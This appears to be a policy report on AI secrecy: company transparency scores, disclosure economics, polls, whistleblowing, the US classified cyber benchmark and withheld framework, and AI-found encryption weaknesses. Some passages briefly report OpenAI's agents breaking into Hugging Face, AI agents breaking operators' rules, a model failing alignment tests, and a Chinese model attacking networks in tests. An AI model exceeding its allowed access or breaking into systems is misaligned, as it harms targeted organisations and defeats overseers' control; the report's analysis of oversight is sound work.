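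One remedy is to let an independent examiner see the secret material and report whether the secrecy is justified. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let staff from the evaluator METR and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research work in its offices for six days. METR then published a report based on what OpenAI had let it see. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to let outside evaluators verify that his company keeps its safety commitments. Such arrangements are worth having, though the developer still sets the terms.

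Another remedy is to make companies state their reasons for withholding information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety documents but lets them black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they remove, as far as those concerns allow, but readers still have to trust that the descriptions and reasons are accurate.

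### How much the companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure developers' openness. Foundation models, which include frontier models, are large models that people can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Some indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy. Others cover the model's properties, abilities, risks and tests, or what happens after release, including its use and effects.

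The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41 in 2025, but the fall exaggerates how much less open the companies became. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. It also added four companies, which scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without them, the average would have been about 49. Some of the decline was real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used in training, but in 2025 it did not. The share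 of companies that agreed to submit a report to the researchers also fell, from 74% to 30%.

A high score means that outsiders have more information for judging a company's models, not that the models are safe. A developer with reckless practices could still score well by describing them in full. Releasing a model's parameters is not enough to score well, since DeepSeek and Alibaba both did this and still ranked in the bottom half.

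The companies tend to publish the results of many safety tests, but Wan and colleagues found that they often say too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can do well without having the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

### Why silence does not always give a company away

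An argument from economics implies that this kind of secrecy should collapse by itself. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, reasoned that sensible buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news. Sellers with good news therefore publish it, which makes the remaining silence look worse and pushes the next-best seller to publish too.

Suppose five firms have tested their models and got safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each firm may disclose its score or stay silent, but it cannot lie. The public knows the five scores but not which firm got which, so it rates every silent firm at the average of the silent group.

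| Firms still silent | Public's rating of a silent firm | Best silent firm, if disclosure is free | Best silent firm, if disclosure costs 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | Discloses (90 beats 50) | Discloses (75 beats 50) |
| 70, 50, 30, 10 | 40 | Discloses (70 beats 40) | Discloses (55 beats 40) |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | Discloses (50 beats 30) | Discloses (35 beats 30) |
| 30, 10 | 20 | Discloses (30 beats 20) | Stays silent (20 beats 15) |
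| 10 | 10 | Gains nothing by disclosing | Not reached |

If disclosure does firms no harm, they disclose one after another until only the firm at 10 is silent, and everyone can infer its score. Disclosure may harm a firm, though, because a detailed safety report can help rivals or people who are suing it. If that harm equals 15 points, the firm at 30 would end up with 15 by publishing but gets 20 by staying silent, so it stays silent along with the firm at 10. The public rates both at 20, which is 10 points too low for the firm at 30 and 10 points too high for the firm at 10. If the harm were 25 points, the firm at 50 would stay silent as well.

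The outcome also depends on how suspicious people are. If they assumed from the start that every silent firm was a 10, the firm at 30 would publish even though it would lose 15 points by doing so, since 15 is better than 10. Distrust of silent firms can therefore be useful, provided that people reward firms that publish.

The argument does not fit AI very well because Grossman and Milgrom assumed that buyers could verify whatever a seller disclosed. Outsiders usually can't verify a developer's safety results, for the reasons Wan and colleagues found, so a firm that deserves a 30 might run an easy test and announce a 70. Once people realize this, they discount honest announcements too, and a firm that deserves a 70 has less reason to announce it.

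The argument also assumes that everyone knows each firm has a score, but nobody outside a developer has a full list of the tests it has run. Suppose that five more firms never tested their models, and that people expect such firms to average 50. Once the firms at 90, 70 and 50 have published, the firms at 30 and 10 and the five untested ones remain silent, and their expected average is about 41. The firm at 30 then looks better if it stays silent, even though publishing would take no money or effort. A rule that required every developer to run a specified test, or at least to say whether it had run one, would remove this reason to stay silent.

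Finally, someone has to notice what companies disclose and what they leave out. Few people will read a 244-page model card, and fewer will notice that a competitor's card lacks a chapter. Business customers are more likely to ask questions before they buy, and the three most transparent companies in the index all sell mainly to businesses. That fits the theory, although three companies is a small sample. Wan and colleagues suggest that the major developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one. They do not expect market forces to make companies more open about several of the topics on which companies are most secretive.

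### What Americans want disclosed

The law could force AI companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 89% of Americans supported such a requirement. Support hardly differed by party, at 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Verasight found strong support among 63% of people aged 65 and over, compared with 47% of those under 30.

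The question had no "don't know" option, so people who had never thought about safety tests had to pick a side, and disclosure sounds like the harmless choice. Elsewhere in the survey, Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, the government or Anthropic. Here people could say they were not familiar enough with the situation, and 56% did.

The question also did not mention any drawbacks. The same survey shows how easily a proposal can win a majority under these conditions. Verasight asked about a bill that would make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. When the question attributed the bill to an unnamed senator, 69% supported it, and when it named Bernie Sanders, 64% did. The bill would seize an enormous amount of private property. It is hard to believe that two-thirds of Americans had weighed the consequences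 and would still support it after hearing the arguments against it.

Support for disclosure was 20 points higher and equal in both parties, so it is probably firmer. Few Americans object to the idea, and a politician who backed it would risk little, but the result doesn't show how much people would give up for it. They may well accept slower progress, since 86% in the Quinnipiac University Poll wanted independent safety standards even if development slowed. But disclosure has other drawbacks. The full results of a test of hacking skill might show criminals which attacks work, or show a Chinese developer how to catch up. In Verasight's survey, 65% were at least somewhat concerned about the United States falling behind China, compared with at least 85% for every other danger listed. Pollsters could learn more by telling a random half of respondents about one of these drawbacks and measuring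 how far support drops.

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) used a somewhat harder test, making 1,007 likely voters choose between policies. Mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. However, the institute favours regulation, and choosing a policy over its alternatives does not show that voters would pay for it.

People also think about aspects of AI other than secrecy. In April 2026, YouGov had an AI program interview 1,184 Americans about what they would tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. About a third (32%) brought up corporate responsibility, a theme that included transparency, and most of their comments on it were negative. Almost twice as many talked about AI's everyday uses. The participants volunteered to chat with an AI, so they don't represent the public, but nobody prompted them to mention transparency.

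Companies do not necessarily disclose what people care about most. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* asked 2,012 Americans to rank AI issues in March 2026. The top priorities were preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data. Just Capital then examined what 110 companies, most of which use AI but are not frontier developers, disclosed about the technology. Only 16 mentioned preventing harm, deception and manipulation.

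Americans are much less keen on rules that the companies propose themselves. Of Verasight's respondents, 43% thought these proposals mainly benefit the companies, 9% thought they mainly protect the public, and a third were unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, the first two shares rise to 64% and 13%. The wording may have widened the gap a little, because the unfavourable answer included a plausible explanation, that the companies want to favour established firms and block competition.

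People who see a company's proposals for regulation as self-serving are unlikely to assume it has good reasons for withholding test results, though Verasight did not ask why people think companies withhold them. This suspicion also means that an honest developer can gain less by publishing its results, because many people will see a reassuring report as public relations.

### Disclosure from inside

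Some employees are willing to disclose what their company has not published, and SB 53 protects some of these disclosures. The act covers employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting, or use contracts to prevent them from reporting, when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person who used it informed.

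These rules cover reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can investigate, but not social media posts, interviews with journalists or messages to outside safety researchers. An official who receives a report may be able to act on it, but the public may never hear of it. The two best-known warnings of autumn 2026 came from people who had decided to leave and speak publicly.

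Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Neither company immediately answered requests for comment, although Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

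Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, and that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He did not reveal a hidden test result or accuse the companies of faking their safety work. His evidence concerned the companies' priorities, which outsiders find harder to observe than their products.

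Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models act as people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This was his personal view, not a company statement, but it deserves some weight because a senior employee has little to gain by saying his employer has not solved its central problem.

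David Robinson's departure from OpenAI bears more directly on what the public gets to read, because he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its frontier releases. On 3 October he published an essay in The Atlantic calling the company's culture broken. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, finding the problems and then strengthening the safeguards makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection and slower planning. He criticised how OpenAI develops and releases models, which does not imply that the reports he oversaw were false.

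People who resign in protest are unrepresentative of a company's staff, and Robinson acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm. Those who stay are not neutral either, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and an employee who held stock could lose a lot of money by alarming investors.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He said it was also strengthening security in its test environments and working more with outside evaluators. Five days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly on alignment tests. The cancellation supports Pusateri's reply, but it also fits Robinson's complaint that OpenAI finds serious problems late.

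## Government classification of AI testing

Until June 2026, people who doubted a developer's account of its own model could sometimes compare it with an official one, because CAISI tested frontier models and published some of its findings. The Trump administration then moved the government's tests of models' hacking skills into a classified process, and later refused to publish the rules for how developers submit their models. People who distrust developers now depend on agencies whose findings they mostly cannot read.

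### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process". The benchmark, or standardized test, covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", such as skill at breaking into computer systems, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might still get a low score.

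The order also requires the NSA director to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director must first consult the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role, through CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

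Developers deal with the government through a separate, voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners". These organisations get the model early, partly so they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids.

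The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer used the full 30 days and then gave its partners access two weeks before the public, the public would wait about six weeks. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

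It is unclear how much developers learn in return, because officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The threshold for coverage is also secret and shared on the same terms, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so a company may not be able to predict whether the model it is training will be covered. The order sets no deadline for an answer, provides no appeal, and does not require anyone to report the results to Congress or the public.

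Another clause says that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory licence for releasing a model. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said it was not conducting oversight of AI models, which it called government overreach. Supporters describe the benefit more modestly. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) promises the government an "early look" at powerful models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the benchmark a stronger basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order, because the benchmark could measure when a model has become dangerous.

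### The closure and the lawsuit

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials had CAISI take down the announcement. A few days after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, though it kept testing models internally. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

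The Journal's sources gave two explanations for the halt. One was that officials had become more worried about national security after seeing what models such as Anthropic's Mythos could do. The other came from some people in the administration, who thought that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Both may be true, since officials who fear a danger often want to be in charge of dealing with it.

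The halt was partial. On 23 July, NIST (2026) released findings that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The model completed a simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) had succeeded in six or seven. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

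The administration may be withholding bad news about Chinese models as well as American ones. Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that CAISI was also refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. By November the unit, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

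Three days after the Journal's report, on 12 June, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau used a much stronger power. It issued a directive on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within ninety minutes nobody in the world could use them. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, describes the episode. The government had never before used this power to restrict access to an AI model. It later let a small group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or explaining its choice, and then lifted all the controls on 30 June.

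De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the shutdown lasted nineteen days and that customers learned without warning that the government could switch off a critical supplier. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked with Anthropic during that time to strengthen the models' security. The shutdown may therefore have done some good, but outsiders cannot judge whether it was worth the disruption without a published account of the danger.

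On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company saying this should not become the "long-term default". The general release followed on 9 July.

Both episodes preceded the voluntary framework and make it look less voluntary. A developer can legally decline to take part, but it has seen the government take a competitor's models off the market in an afternoon, so the threat of similar treatment is credible. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order actually created an involuntary system of approval before release. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, since two cases in one month do not show how officials would treat a company that refused.

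The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but kept it private. The order had classified the benchmark but not the framework, so policymakers expected to read it. A White House official told Axios that the framework's unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August officials reviewed it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Uninvited companies and American allies learned nothing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

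Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for granting access to models, but expressly not for the classified benchmark or threshold. In mid-September the government released 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) found that the pages revealed little more than the names of two officials involved in the discussions.

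On 30 October, the government refused to produce the key documents despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the refusal and the accompanying index, which describes each withheld document without revealing its contents. The government withheld in full all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages: a seven-page framework dated 31 July, a seven-page draft of the executive order, and 28 letters and emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

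The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which protects only information that an agency has properly classified. But the official who spoke to Axios in August had treated the framework as unclassified. Either someone classified at least part of it later, which the rules allow under stricter conditions, or the official spoke imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

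The refusal shows that the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies gave to the National Cyber Director's office. This suggests that existing customers of frontier developers have a better chance of early access. It also shows that the letters and emails began on 25 June, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The only record the government identified on the framework's legal basis was the May draft of the order itself.

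### Secret questions and secret rules

Officials can keep an AI test's questions secret while disclosing that the test exists, how they choose which models to examine, and how each model did. They can also keep the selection criteria and results secret. Two academic works help to sort out which of these kinds of secrecy a democracy can accept.

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson points out that citizens need to know what officials do to hold them to account, but that officials can carry out some policies only in secret. Police who announced where their unmarked cars were waiting, for example, would catch few speeding drivers. Thompson argues that a government may keep a secret if citizens and their representatives can openly debate whether it should. People can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars without knowing where the cars are.

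The classified benchmark passes this test fairly well. The president announced in a published order that it would exist, measure cyber capabilities and be secret, so anyone can argue that this is a mistake. The framework does worse. Its existence is public, but the White House gave no security reason in August for withholding it, and outsiders can't tell whether the rules need secrecy without knowing roughly what they cover.

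*Deep Secrecy* (2010), by the legal scholar David Pozen, classifies secrets by how much outsiders know about what is being kept from them. A secret is shallow if people know that it exists and can form some idea of its contents, and deep if they don't suspect that there is anything to ask about. Depth is a matter of degree and depends on how many and what sorts of people know of the secret, how much they know and how soon they find out.

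By this measure, the framework is a fairly shallow secret. Journalists know its date, its length and roughly what it covers, and Protect Democracy could sue for it because it knew what to request. A much deeper secret would be one in which the NSA found an alarming ability in an unannounced model, and both the agency and the developer kept quiet. Journalists would not know to request the report, and members of Congress would not know to ask about it at a hearing. The order does nothing to prevent this. An annual count of the models reviewed and restricted would make such a secret shallower, because people would at least know that something had happened.

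Officials can also keep a deep secret without classifying anything. In August 2025, Wired revealed that NIST had organised a red-teaming exercise in October 2024, in which participants deliberately tried to make AI systems misbehave and found 139 new ways to do so. NIST had never published its report, and for months hardly anyone outside the exercise knew the report existed. People involved told Wired that NIST had held back several AI documents to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

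Developers of AI tests commonly keep only the questions secret, so that models can't learn them in training. CAISI's partner Scale AI withheld the 600 questions in DualChem, which cover chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. But it announced the test, described its purpose and reported that about 30 frontier models averaged roughly 50% accuracy, with the best at around 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

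The parts of the federal process differ in how much secrecy they need.

| Part of the process | Who can see it | Could officials publish it without giving the test away? |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and simulated targets | Cleared officials | No |
| Threshold for a covered model | Cleared officials, and developers "as appropriate" | In part, as a public rule of thumb |
| Text of the framework | Officials and participating companies | Probably, apart from any technical passages |
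| Names of trusted partners | Officials and the developer concerned | Yes, though they reveal who a company's customers are |
| Outcome of a review | Officials and the developer, unless one of them announces it | Usually, once the model is on sale |

Export controls show that a government can publish its criteria while keeping its methods secret. De Mooy notes that for decades the American rules have included public technical limits, such as encryption key length or computing hardware performance, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. For example, encryption with a key longer than 56 bits can bring a product under the controls. An exporter can tell from the key length that it must consult the rules, without learning which codes the NSA can break.

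The comparison is imperfect because a company chooses the length of a key but discovers how well a model can hack only after training it. Regulators have therefore often used the amount of computation in training as a substitute, since a company can calculate it beforehand. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. But De Mooy warns that a company can also keep a model just below the threshold, or make an existing model more dangerous with extra training that hardly adds to the total.

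She therefore recommends a public threshold only as a screen, so that developers know when to expect a review. Officials could still use classified tests to find out whether a model above the threshold is dangerous, and they could examine models below it that showed signs of unusual skill. This would remove much of developers' uncertainty without revealing any test questions.

### The argument for classification

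The argument for classifying the whole process depends on three premises: published tests help attackers, disclosing part of the process would reveal the rest, and overseers with security clearance can check the work on the public's behalf. If all three hold, secrecy protects people and only slightly weakens accountability.

The first premise is clearly true of some information. A detailed test of hacking skill may describe a working attack, or identify a type of system that models break into easily. A foreign intelligence service may also learn from it which weaknesses the NSA knows about. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public out of a similar fear of misuse.

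This justifies hiding the attack but not necessarily the score. NIST published Kimi K3's success rate and the kinds of network it concluded the model could attack, but a criminal would still have had to work out how to attack them. The score alone may tell criminals which model to use, which is a reasonable worry if the model is about to be released or thieves could steal it. The worry is weaker for a model on general sale. Criminals can test that model themselves, while a hospital's security staff may not have the time or skill to do so, so publishing the score helps defenders more.

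The second premise is a version of what lawyers call the mosaic theory, which holds that an adversary can assemble harmless facts into a damaging picture. Suppose outsiders can score models from 0 to 100 on a public test of hacking skill, and the government announces that a model scoring 60 is not covered while one scoring 70 is. Everyone then knows that the threshold lies between 60 and 70. A developer that disliked reviews might train its next model to score lower on such tests, and it could use each new announcement to estimate more precisely how much lower the score needs to be.

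Disclosure does reveal the threshold, but not the questions or methods behind it. Governments have published thresholds under export controls for decades because companies need to know when the rules apply to them. The mosaic theory also has no clear limit. Almost any fact might help someone infer another, so officials can use the theory to withhold the length of a review or the name of an agency. A fair compromise is to require officials to explain which secret a particular disclosure would expose.

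De Mooy suggests publishing annual figures on the number of reviews, their length and their results. Even these would reveal some information, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. If the government reported that it had restricted one model in a year, observers would quickly guess which one from a delayed release. But the restriction of Fable 5 was hard for the public to miss, and companies sometimes announce reviews themselves. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. In such cases the figures would add little to what adversaries already know.

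The third premise matters most for democratic accountability. Citizens already accept that cleared members of Congress oversee spies on their behalf, and few people want the CIA to publish its plans. Inspectors general can investigate agencies from within. Judges can read withheld records in private, although courts usually defer to the government on national security.

The order does not require a report to any of these people. Protect Democracy alleged in September that Congress had not seen the framework's rules. In a letter on 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd relied on the Wall Street Journal for the news that CAISI had to stop publishing (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna's letter also cited public reporting. These letters show that two members with a strong interest in the subject had to learn of the change from the press, though members of the intelligence committees may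 have had private briefings.

Congress could fix this by law. De Mooy mentions a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. She also proposes that the reviewing authority alert Congress or an inspector general when it fails to report, and that the programme end if the failures continue, unless Congress renews it. With changes like these, the third premise would be fairly strong. Today the public has little evidence that anyone outside the executive branch is checking the work.

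Budd supports much of what the administration is doing. He praised the NSA's expertise in cybersecurity and worried about foreign theft of American technology. But he also asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, since published findings help other researchers and deter businesses from using unsafe Chinese models. He evidently saw no conflict between classified testing at the NSA and open research at CAISI.

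Some defenders think the critics overestimate what the government is hiding. A columnist for Semafor wrote that "there isn't a ball to hide yet", because scientists do not know exactly how large language models work or whether anyone can fully control them. On this view, the framework mainly gives the government a head start preparing for new models, including for its own hacking and defence. Publishing it would not produce a reliable safety standard because nobody has one. The columnist compared AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and research to become safe.

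This is a good reason not to issue a public certificate of safety, which might only create unwarranted trust. But immature science generally improves faster when outsiders can criticise it, and aviation became safer partly because investigators published what they learned from crashes. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and METR both published detailed reports within about six weeks. Protect Democracy argues that researchers working on that kind of failure cannot tell whether the government's framework tests for it. They may duplicate the government's work or wrongly assume that it already addresses the problem.

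Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, whose parameters anyone can download. This weakens the case for secrecy a little further, because an attacker can study an open model such as Kimi K3 at home for as long as he likes, whatever the government conceals about its tests of closed models. The best closed models are still more capable than open ones, so keeping their abilities secret still has some value.

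### Secrecy outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems that companies or governments market or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence agency can use such a system without publishing anything about it under the act. The act still covers a general-purpose model that a company sells to the public, even if an army also uses it, and the text of the law states the computing threshold that brings a model under the strictest rules. The American process, by contrast, keeps secret the testing of products that ordinary people may use.

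American secrecy can also affect other countries' testing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that outsiders still did not know whether the framework stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute might lose early access to some American models, and the public would lose one of the few official sources that still publish findings about them.

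### The missing survey

No known survey has directly measured whether people think a government should classify its tests of AI models. Pew found that most Americans lack confidence in the government to regulate AI, but this doesn't show what they think about classification. Someone who distrusts officials may want to see their results, but may also accept that a test of a model's hacking skill should stay secret. Verasight's question about disclosing safety tests doesn't show this either, because it was about companies and left out national security.

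A useful survey would ask separately about secret test questions, secret rules and secret results, since many people might accept the first but reject the others. It should also let people say they have no opinion, since probably few Americans have heard of the classified benchmark.

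## Secret discoveries and official reassurance

An attacker learns little from a model's score on a hacking test, but a method for breaking encryption could give him most of what he needs. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it protects bank transfers, medical records and much other internet traffic. In 2026, AI developers found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind it. They told the US government, which kept the matter from the public for months. Few people would want the methods published while banks still depend on the affected systems. But while the methods stay secret, citizens have to judge official statements about a danger they cannot examine.

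### The encryption warning of December 2026

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration and the developers began talking privately in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

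Rumours spread in late November. Cryptocurrencies rely on encryption to prevent theft, so the people who run them reacted early. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that the Ethereum Foundation doubled the team that protects its network, while analysts at K33 Research argued that recent AI mathematics had not shown that Bitcoin's encryption was compromised. On 29 November an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, and some readers guessed that Anthropic was about to announce a major break. Weis had to explain that the group was independent of Anthropic.

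The next day Anthropic published findings on "post-quantum" encryption, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems. The NSA was worried about different discoveries, which nobody has published, but some people then concluded that the rumours were unfounded.

On 2 December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. Arab News reported in *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* that the agency called these discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The NSA also urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office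 of the National Cyber Director wrote that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", an assessment they had reached in consultation with the companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large technology companies backed the call to upgrade that evening. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote: "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet." The browser makers Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from one widely used method, according to a timeline in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Elon Musk warned the public that day and wrote the next day that there was no immediate risk.

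The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. The agency had made the request before the rumours began, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of press coverage. The NSA wanted the companies to limit such work to small teams that coordinated closely with the agency. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that there had been a new and valid discovery. He too said there was no immediate danger.

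On 5 December the two companies confirmed in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They repeated that there was no immediate threat to the public and announced no pause. The French news agency AFP took their wording to mean that they were still testing, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). VandeHei wrote the next day that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

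### Careful disclosure or slower research

The companies' statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) distinguishes caution in disclosing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. She supports caution when people need time to assess a weakness and protect against it. But she argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a handful of laboratories. If American companies stop looking, she says, adversaries can still find the same weaknesses.

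The events of 2026 offer some support for this. Two rival companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a capable third could too. However, both had unreleased models that were probably better than anything available to most adversaries, so a pause might still have gained some months.

Intelligence officials had a different worry, that China could steal the companies' work. Research produces results that can be stolen, and the companies' security is imperfect. Goldwasser's argument does not fully answer this, because a thief does not have to make the discovery himself. But the risk of theft is mainly a reason to guard the results and limit who sees them, which the companies say they have done. If the NSA wanted small, closely supervised teams rather than a complete halt, the two sides were closer than the word "pause" implies, though they would still disagree about whether academic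 cryptographers should take part.

Goldwasser's article discloses that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products and benefits from confidence in cryptography. But readers can easily check her main point without trusting her, because the history of codebreaking contains many cases of independent discovery.

### What the public did not learn

The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Neither they nor the government has publicly named all the affected systems, although they say NIST's post-quantum standards are not among them. The NSA and CAISI knew of the problem in the summer. Cloudflare got a briefing at some point, and Whitehouse knew enough to call the discovery valid. A small company that stores patients' records learned of it from the news in December.

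The public also did not know about the request to pause. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he thinks the government handled the encryption problem sensibly. His account is hard to reconcile with the White House's claim in June that it was not overseeing AI models.

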